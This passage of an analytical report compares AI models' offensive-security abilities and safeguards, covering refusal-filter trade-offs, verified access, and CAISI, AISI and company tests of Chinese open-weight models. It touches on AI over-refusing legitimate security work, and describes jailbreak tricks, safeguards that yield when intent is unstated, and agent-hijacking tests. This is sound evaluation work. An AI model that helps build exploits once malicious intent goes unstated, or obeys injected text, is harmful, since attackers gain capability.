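When attackers send 100 of the 10,000 requests, the stricter filter stops 25 more of their requests and 1,287 more from defenders, or about 51 defenders' requests for each extra attacker's request. If attackers sent 1,000 of the 10,000, it would stop 250 more of their requests and 1,170 more from defenders, or fewer than five defenders' requests for each extra attacker's request. The best setting therefore depends on how common attackers are, which is hard to measure when their requests look like everyone else's.

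Whether blocking requests is worthwhile also depends on what happens afterwards. Blocking 51 defenders to stop one attacker may be worthwhile if each defender loses five minutes and the attacker would have shut down a hospital. It is not worthwhile if the attacker gets the same help from another model. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model hinders defenders less, but also gives attackers some help.

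Checking who users are can improve this trade-off. If 60% of the defenders' requests come from verified accounts, which the stricter filter exempts, the filter blocks 594 of their requests instead of 1,485. It still stops 95 of the attackers' 100 requests if none come from verified accounts, and about 86 if 10 do.

### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The company argued that its restrictions had hindered legitimate security work and that verifying users' identities would reduce this friction. Verified users still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission. Researchers who need the most permissive models must apply to an invitation-only part of the programme.

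In April, OpenAI expanded its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs. OpenAI gave American and British government testers access to the model so they could assess its abilities and safeguards.

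Admitting thousands of people reaches far more defenders than admitting only selected organisations, but it also gives OpenAI more people to vet. An identity check doesn't show what someone intends or whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, so OpenAI keeps its usage rules in place for verified users. People who misuse the model under their real names also have more to lose, though this matters less if the account is stolen.

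People who can't or won't pass the checks are left out, and they may include hobbyists who report flaws for free. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive work, but it wants partners with a proven record, so a newcomer may not qualify. Its separate tier for government work excludes general corporate security and resale, so a company that defends both a ministry and private clients could use that access only for the ministry.

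Verification and monitoring also require users to give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it won't train models on this data and logs every time a person looks at it. A security team whose contracts forbid outside storage of incident data couldn't use either model on that data, even if the filter never blocked a request.

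## How assessments differ between research communities and countries

In the summer of 2026, testers reached four different conclusions about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched Anthropic's best model at finding some kinds of bugs, trailed American models by four months in one estimate and by almost seven in another, and solved nothing in one company's set of attack scenarios. All four conclusions can be true, because the testers gave the model different tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement between research communities, and between countries, also comes from differences in the tasks they use.

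### What each community measures

Machine-learning researchers mostly want to rank models, so they prefer tests that a program can score and other teams can rerun. They also benefit when others adopt their benchmark. Academic security researchers usually propose a method, such as a new way of finding flaws, and must show that it beats earlier ones. Security companies measure what customers pay for, typically time saved or flaws found, and they don't have to publish bad results. AI developers want to show that a model is both capable and safe. State agencies ask how much a model would help an attacker and how soon others will have the same ability, and they may keep some of the evidence secret.

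Assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai reported coding results that placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it published no scores for attack skills or safeguards. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and never released. No model can have trained on that test, which is a good reason to trust the lower estimate, but outsiders can't check the test's quality.

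Companies that buy or build security products seem to want more testing than they get. In a survey reported in *AI Reshapes Cybersecurity* (2026), a Chinese market report by Shushuo Anquan, about a third of companies named a lack of evaluations as an obstacle to using AI, and about 60% named poor data. The report estimates that only about 7% of academic research on AI for security goes into building benchmarks, compared with 25% for automating security operations.

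### Pitfalls in 72 academic papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) audited their own field. They searched papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and selected the 72 whose research required a language model. About half of these papers use models for security work, such as finding flaws, and the rest study the security of the models. Two of the 15 reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed any differences.

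| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version not given | 62 | 0 |
| Test data may be in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Findings about one model applied to others | 34 | 5 |
| Input cut short to fit the model's limit | 24 | 10 |
| Same or too vague instructions for every model | 23 | 5 |
| Model may rely on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Training data from the internet, not checked for tampering | 20 | 0 |
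| Labels written by a model and not checked | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text written by models | at least 10 | 0 |

The counts include papers in which the reviewers thought a pitfall was likely or found it in only part of the work. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

The finding that every paper had at least one pitfall is less serious than it sounds. The most common pitfall, an unclear model version, makes a result hard to repeat but doesn't make it wrong. For 27 of the 47 papers with possible contamination, the reviewers had no direct evidence and inferred it from signs such as a test set that was public before the model's training ended.

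Still, the pitfalls can change results a lot. Evertz and colleagues repeated a hateful-post detection study that had named its model only as "GPT-4". One version of the model caught 82% of the hateful posts and a later version caught 41%. They also trained models to detect flawed code and found that leaking 20% of the test data into the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Leakage alone could therefore explain why a new method beats an old one by 0.05. About 49% of the flawed functions were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit in such studies, so the model may never have seen the faulty line.

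Papers on repairing flaws averaged 2.5 fully present pitfalls, compared with 1.4 for papers on fuzzing. Fuzzing researchers run the program and count the failures, which leaves less room for bad labels. But the comparison includes only six repair papers and eight fuzzing papers, so the difference could easily be chance.

The audit covers only academics, so it can't show whether companies or agencies do better. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 would pass on the most common pitfall because it names the exact version and settings. CAISI also first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure it was running the model properly. Its results illustrate how much instructions matter, as the model scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

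### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, which belongs to NIST, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. These are the scores on two tests of attack skills, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
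| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% is its share of all available credit, not the share of flaws it fully exploited.

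To compare models tested on different tasks, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the higher-scoring one should solve it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). GLM-5.2 scored level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

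For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters around them switched off. The public can't get those versions, but anyone can download GLM-5.2. The gap between what an ordinary attacker could do with each model may therefore be smaller than the gap in the table.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But in ten ExploitBench tasks, each up to 300 steps long, it never refused to help build an exploit. The model's safeguards seem to respond more to stated intentions than to the work itself. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also remove them.

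GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through the emails or documents that an agent reads. None of 31 public attack texts worked. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks, and the model withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American models.

In the safeguard tests, the American models had their usual filters, while the Chinese model had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into it. CAISI acknowledges that its results don't cover any extra filters Z.ai's own online service may have. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, but it may understate the safeguards of the service Z.ai sells.

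CAISI's earlier assessments also found Chinese models behind American ones. In 2025, CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20% more security and programming tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, and that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than leading American models. The hijacking result evidently doesn't apply to every Chinese model, given GLM-5.2's results a year later.

In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied at 40.0% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, DeepSeek V3.1 36.7% and GPT-5 65.6%. The gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench is more than modest, but it is not very certain because the test is small.

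The American and British institutes jointly assessed a later Kimi model, Kimi K3, a week after its release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not reach the final stage, running code of its choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

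Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the leading American models scored 76.2% on average and that the assessors didn't name them. Because the models are unnamed, the gap is harder to interpret than the one in the GLM-5.2 assessment. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that no model had completed before April. That result matters more to a defender than the gap does, and the title's "well behind", though accurate, could obscure it.

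The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier. The stated error on the lower score is 0.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The assessors don't explain it, but the set-up probably differed. Kimi K3 leads by at least 8 points with either score, so the ranking doesn't change, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between models on this test is weak evidence that one is better.

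### The British estimate of the lag

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI reports the gap between open-weight and closed models in months rather than as a score. Researchers tested an open-weight model, found the leading closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases. Defenders can use this number directly as a rough estimate of how long it takes before anyone can download an ability that only a few companies now control.

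The main evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI and CAISI therefore agree that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. They mostly used different tasks, which makes the agreement more convincing, although the two institutes work closely together and could overlook some of the same things.

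On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it gives this result less weight. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The published estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag leaves out the worst result. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for security even when it was released, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. CAISI, in the United States, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, averaged over several subjects. The British figure of five months differs mostly because it comes from a set of short security tasks.

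Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones fits the British estimate. The model averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, which was about five months older.

AISI warns against using its figure to predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The open-weight models in the study had caught up with models from before that jump. If the jump takes longer to match, the lag will keep growing until an open-weight model matches it. The lag could also be shorter than AISI measured, because the researchers didn't try to maximise the open-weight models' performance. Better software around a model can improve its results a great deal, as it did for Fudan University's Whitzard agent on CyberGym.

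The two institutes' price comparisons seem to conflict. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. In 2026, AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, on tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek had released a new model in between, but the choice of American model probably matters as much. CAISI's figure is for the one American model that compared well on cost, while AISI chose Opus 4.5 because it performed as well as V4-Pro on security tasks. AISI's figures also use advertised prices, which may not match what users pay.

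### Companies' tests of the same models

Security companies reported both the best and the worst results for GLM-5.2. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a news story based on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios and that the security company Semgrep found it better than Opus 4.8 in some benchmark tests. The headline omits the word "some", although the story also says that the model still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in other areas.

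This is compatible with CAISI's results, because ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location and tests whether it can exploit it. Epoch AI also distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them in its review of Mythos Preview. A Chinese model could easily be close to the American ones at finding flaws and far behind at exploiting them. GLM-5.2 would then be a good choice for a company that only wants its own code checked.

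In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often explored a target or completed an early stage of an attack but didn't solve any challenge in the suite. Kimi K3 was more reliable over long tasks, although it too solved nothing in FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges. Irregular therefore ranks Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, as the government institutes do.

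By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. It is the right standard for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but a poor measure of reliability. In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions, which would worry a defender who wanted to use it.

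These results are only four months apart, so the date of a test can matter more than the tester's nationality. Z.ai has already replaced GLM-5.2, so that model's results no longer represent the current state of Chinese AI.

### Chinese question sets and product evaluations

Chinese researchers have built some of the largest sets of security questions. *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions, most of them collected through a public contest. Nearly all of the team worked at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Experienced security staff judged the quality of the contest entries. The team used an OpenAI model to sort the questions by topic and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to mark the short answers.

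Tencent's own model, Hunyuan-Turbo, came first of 16 on the multiple-choice questions with 94.3%. Tencent had the questions before anyone else, so outsiders can't rule out that it trained the model on them, though nothing suggests it did. The short-answer marking may instead have favoured OpenAI, since an OpenAI model did the marking and OpenAI's models took the top three places. The researchers checked a sample of the marks by hand and thought them fair, but they don't report how often they agreed with the grader.

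SecBench reports separate scores for Chinese and English questions. These are some of the multiple-choice results, in per cent:

| Model | Country | Chinese questions | English questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Turbo | China | 95.6 | 89.0 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 94.5 | 85.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 94.5 | 83.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | US | 92.9 | 83.2 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | US | 91.0 | 80.3 | 10.7 |
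| o1-preview | US | 90.8 | 86.0 | 4.8 |

Jing and colleagues deliberately used different questions in Chinese and English instead of translating them, and the English ones were probably harder. The scores therefore don't show that American models know more about security in Chinese. If Chinese models had a special advantage in Chinese, their scores should fall further on the English questions than the American models' scores do, but Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B lost exactly the same amount.

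Most models did better in English on the short-answer questions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.3% in English and 85.0% in Chinese. But only about 80 of these questions are in English. Llama-3-70B scored 20.6% on the English questions, while a much smaller version of the same model scored 73.1%, so the low score looks more like the result of a technical fault than a lack of knowledge.

Another Chinese benchmark, CS-Eval, divides security into 42 subcategories and tests each at the level of knowledge, ability or application, according to *RedSage* (2026). This division is finer than SecBench's, which only separates remembering facts from reasoning. The finer categories could help a company that needs a model for one narrow job, if each subcategory has enough questions for a reliable score.

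China also has an evaluation scheme for finished security products, run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. gmt8press' *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model* (2026) reports that a power-grid company's security model passed the evaluation in March 2026, the first from the energy industry to do so. The evaluation covered more than 20 abilities, such as detecting malicious emails and web attacks. Some were specific to the power industry, such as recognising malicious traffic in that sector.

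American and British agencies have published few assessments of this kind. They test general models, mainly to learn how dangerous those models are, while the Chinese scheme tests products for buyers. The announcement gives no scores, so a grid operator can tell that the product met a standard, but not by how much or how many false alarms it would raise. A buyer choosing between two products that both passed would still have to test them.

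### Putting the same questions in two languages

Translating a test can help separate a model's knowledge from its command of a language. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) translates three English-language security test sets, including the multiple-choice part of CTIBench, into Korean and Swahili. It measures the quality of the translations and also tests the models on the English originals. If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in Korean, either the language or the translation must be responsible.

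A translated test still measures only what its original writers thought worth asking. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examined how much this matters for general knowledge, not for security. It compared 29 models' scores on translated versions of MMLU, a well-known English test, with their scores on six tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. For a Swedish test close to the school curriculum, the translated scores explained 12.8% of the variation between models beyond what their size and language ability explained. For facts specific to Sweden, the translated scores explained no significant additional variation.

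The same is likely to apply to security. ATT&CK techniques are the same in South Korea and the United States, so translated questions about them should work well. But the rules on when a company must report a break-in differ by country, so an American question translated into Korean would test whether the model knows American law.

### Russian reviews and one company's comparison

*Large Language Models in Information Security and Penetration Testing* (Konev and Payusova, 2025), published in a Russian journal, reviews 50 works. Konev and Payusova started with 16,500 search results, narrowed the topic and dates until 1,490 remained, and selected 38 after reading abstracts and keywords. They added eight works by following references and four from a Russian library. They group the uses of models into planning and decision support, automated penetration testing, testing the models' own security,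 and analysing code.

Konev and Payusova name four limits of large language models: their training data goes out of date, they don't think well enough, they don't set their own goals, and they adapt poorly to systems their training didn't cover. In their view, a model can't replace an ethical hacker's thinking because it relies on ready-made solutions and lacks creativity.

The Russian review covers work up to March 2024, when GPT-4 was the strongest model in most of the studies. British researchers writing then would probably have listed similar limits. The timing may explain why the review seems to directly contradict AISI, which watched OpenAI's Astra models form hypotheses and build their own tools on Zero Energy. Most of the 50 works are in English, so the review reflects the international literature of the time more than any particularly Russian experience.

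Konev and Payusova want to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, but they also make the unusual suggestion of using them to invent unconventional scenarios for penetration tests. This is sensible for brainstorming, since a tester can discard the impossible scenarios, but it would be a bad idea in an incident report.

Namiot's *What LLM Knows About Cybersecurity* surveys the question sets available for testing models, which together contain tens of thousands of questions. They cover routine network operations, such as finding faults and making backups, as well as attacks and encryption. Its references include the American SECURE and the Chinese CS-Eval. Russian researchers who use these sets can compare their results directly with foreign ones, but they also inherit the sets' flaws and choice of laws and standards.

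Another Russian review, *On the Applicability of Large Language Models to Software Vulnerability Management* (Leonov and Buinevich, 2025), concludes that hardly anyone in the country is publishing on language models for managing software vulnerabilities. It examined ten papers from a national index, on subjects such as metalworking, construction and staff training, and only two described a working prototype. However, the search terms were "LLM management" and "language model management", with no word for security or vulnerabilities. That search would miss most papers on the subject, so the review is poor evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

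The most practical Russian study comes from a company. In a 2025 conference talk, Mitrofanov (2025), in *LLM для автоматизации ИБ экспертизы*, described how Positive Technologies, a security firm, labelled malicious code. Someone had to mark the harmful lines in each file and assign them to one of ten classes. The firm's experts labelled 373 of more than 2,000 files in 70 hours of work, spread over three months, or about 11 minutes per file. The firm then compared several models with the experts:

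| Model | Overlap with experts' lines | Overlap with experts' classes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The models differ little in recall. The smallest one has a recall of 0.99 but overlaps with the experts on only about half of the lines, so it may mark too many lines. The firm doesn't report precision, which would show whether it does.

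A Russian security firm chose Llama 3.3, an American open-weight model, to label about 6,600 files at 30 seconds each because it preferred models it could run on its own hardware. Claude's small lead on the harmful lines evidently didn't outweigh that preference. A country's choice of model may therefore be a poor guide to where it thinks the best models come from.

Mitrofanov concludes that models are many times more efficient than security experts, but only if an expert first shows them what to do. The efficiency claim holds for speed, but the study can't show that models are as accurate, because the experts' labels were the answer key and any disagreement counted against the model. He lists a check by a second expert as desirable, and without one it is unknown how closely two experts would have agreed. If the lines they labelled overlapped by only 0.8, Claude would already agree with an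 expert as well as a second expert would.

### Ukrainian security profiles

Ukrainian rules from 2024 require organisations to adapt a basic list of security measures to each system, producing a "target security profile". In *Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling*, Shafranskyi, Stopochkina and Ilin (2026) had language models write these profiles. The model keeps each measure, makes it more specific, strengthens it or replaces it, and can also add new ones. It has to give its reasons, and a person approves the final version.

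Three models wrote a profile for one invented system, and experts reviewed the results:

| Model | Decisions that matched the experts' (%) | Measures that needed only minor edits (%) | Made-up content when details were missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 65 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 25 | 43 |

Claude did best on direct matches. But if the first two columns count separate groups of measures, 10% of Claude's decisions needed major changes, compared with 7% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also asked for clarification more often, which is useful when the description of a system is incomplete, though annoying in a demonstration. Neither ranking is reliable, because both are based on a single system. The paper's conclusion also gives the best match as "up to 80%", while its results give 75%.

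Ukrainian law makes only a limited difference here, because its rules largely translate NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, which Saha and Shukla used to test PACE on American-style policies. A model that has learned the American catalogue has already learned most of the Ukrainian one, but it may lack the parts that Ukraine changed, such as a deadline for reporting incidents. Shafranskyi and colleagues therefore have the model look up the Ukrainian text before it answers, which seems wise even for a model that can reproduce NIST's version from memory.

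### Disagreement about dependence

American and Chinese writers disagree about what the spread of Chinese models means. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei equipment, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The report finds, among other things, that American companies already use the models widely, that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that giving the models away is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.

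CAISI's tests can't confirm or refute most of this, because they measure what a model can do, not why a company released it. The report also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This may be true, but it is hard to disprove, since a clean test result wouldn't count against it. The warning would be more useful with an example that other researchers could check.

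The Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng (2026) took the opposite view when it published a translation of *Red Lines*, a report by the American think tank Center for a New American Security. In their preface, the editors object to the report's purpose, which they describe as lobbying for action to hold China back, and ask readers not to take the report as objective fact. They don't dispute its estimate that Chinese AI is 3 to 12 months behind, or any of its other measurements. In their view, the dangerous dependence is the world's reliance on American software, payment systems and satellites, which the United States can cut off, as it partly did to Russia after the war in Ukraine began.

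The preface is an opinion piece, not a government statement, but the American order that led to all users losing access to Fable 5 in June gives its argument some support. Nobody can cut off a security team's access to a model it has already downloaded. AISI worries about the misuse of open-weight models but also lists this among their benefits.

The two sides describe different risks, and both are real. The supplier of a closed model can withdraw it, and a downloaded model may contain something harmful that nobody has found. It is reasonable for a security team outside both countries to keep a downloaded model as a backup in case a closed one is withdrawn, as long as the team also limits what the downloaded model can reach on its network.
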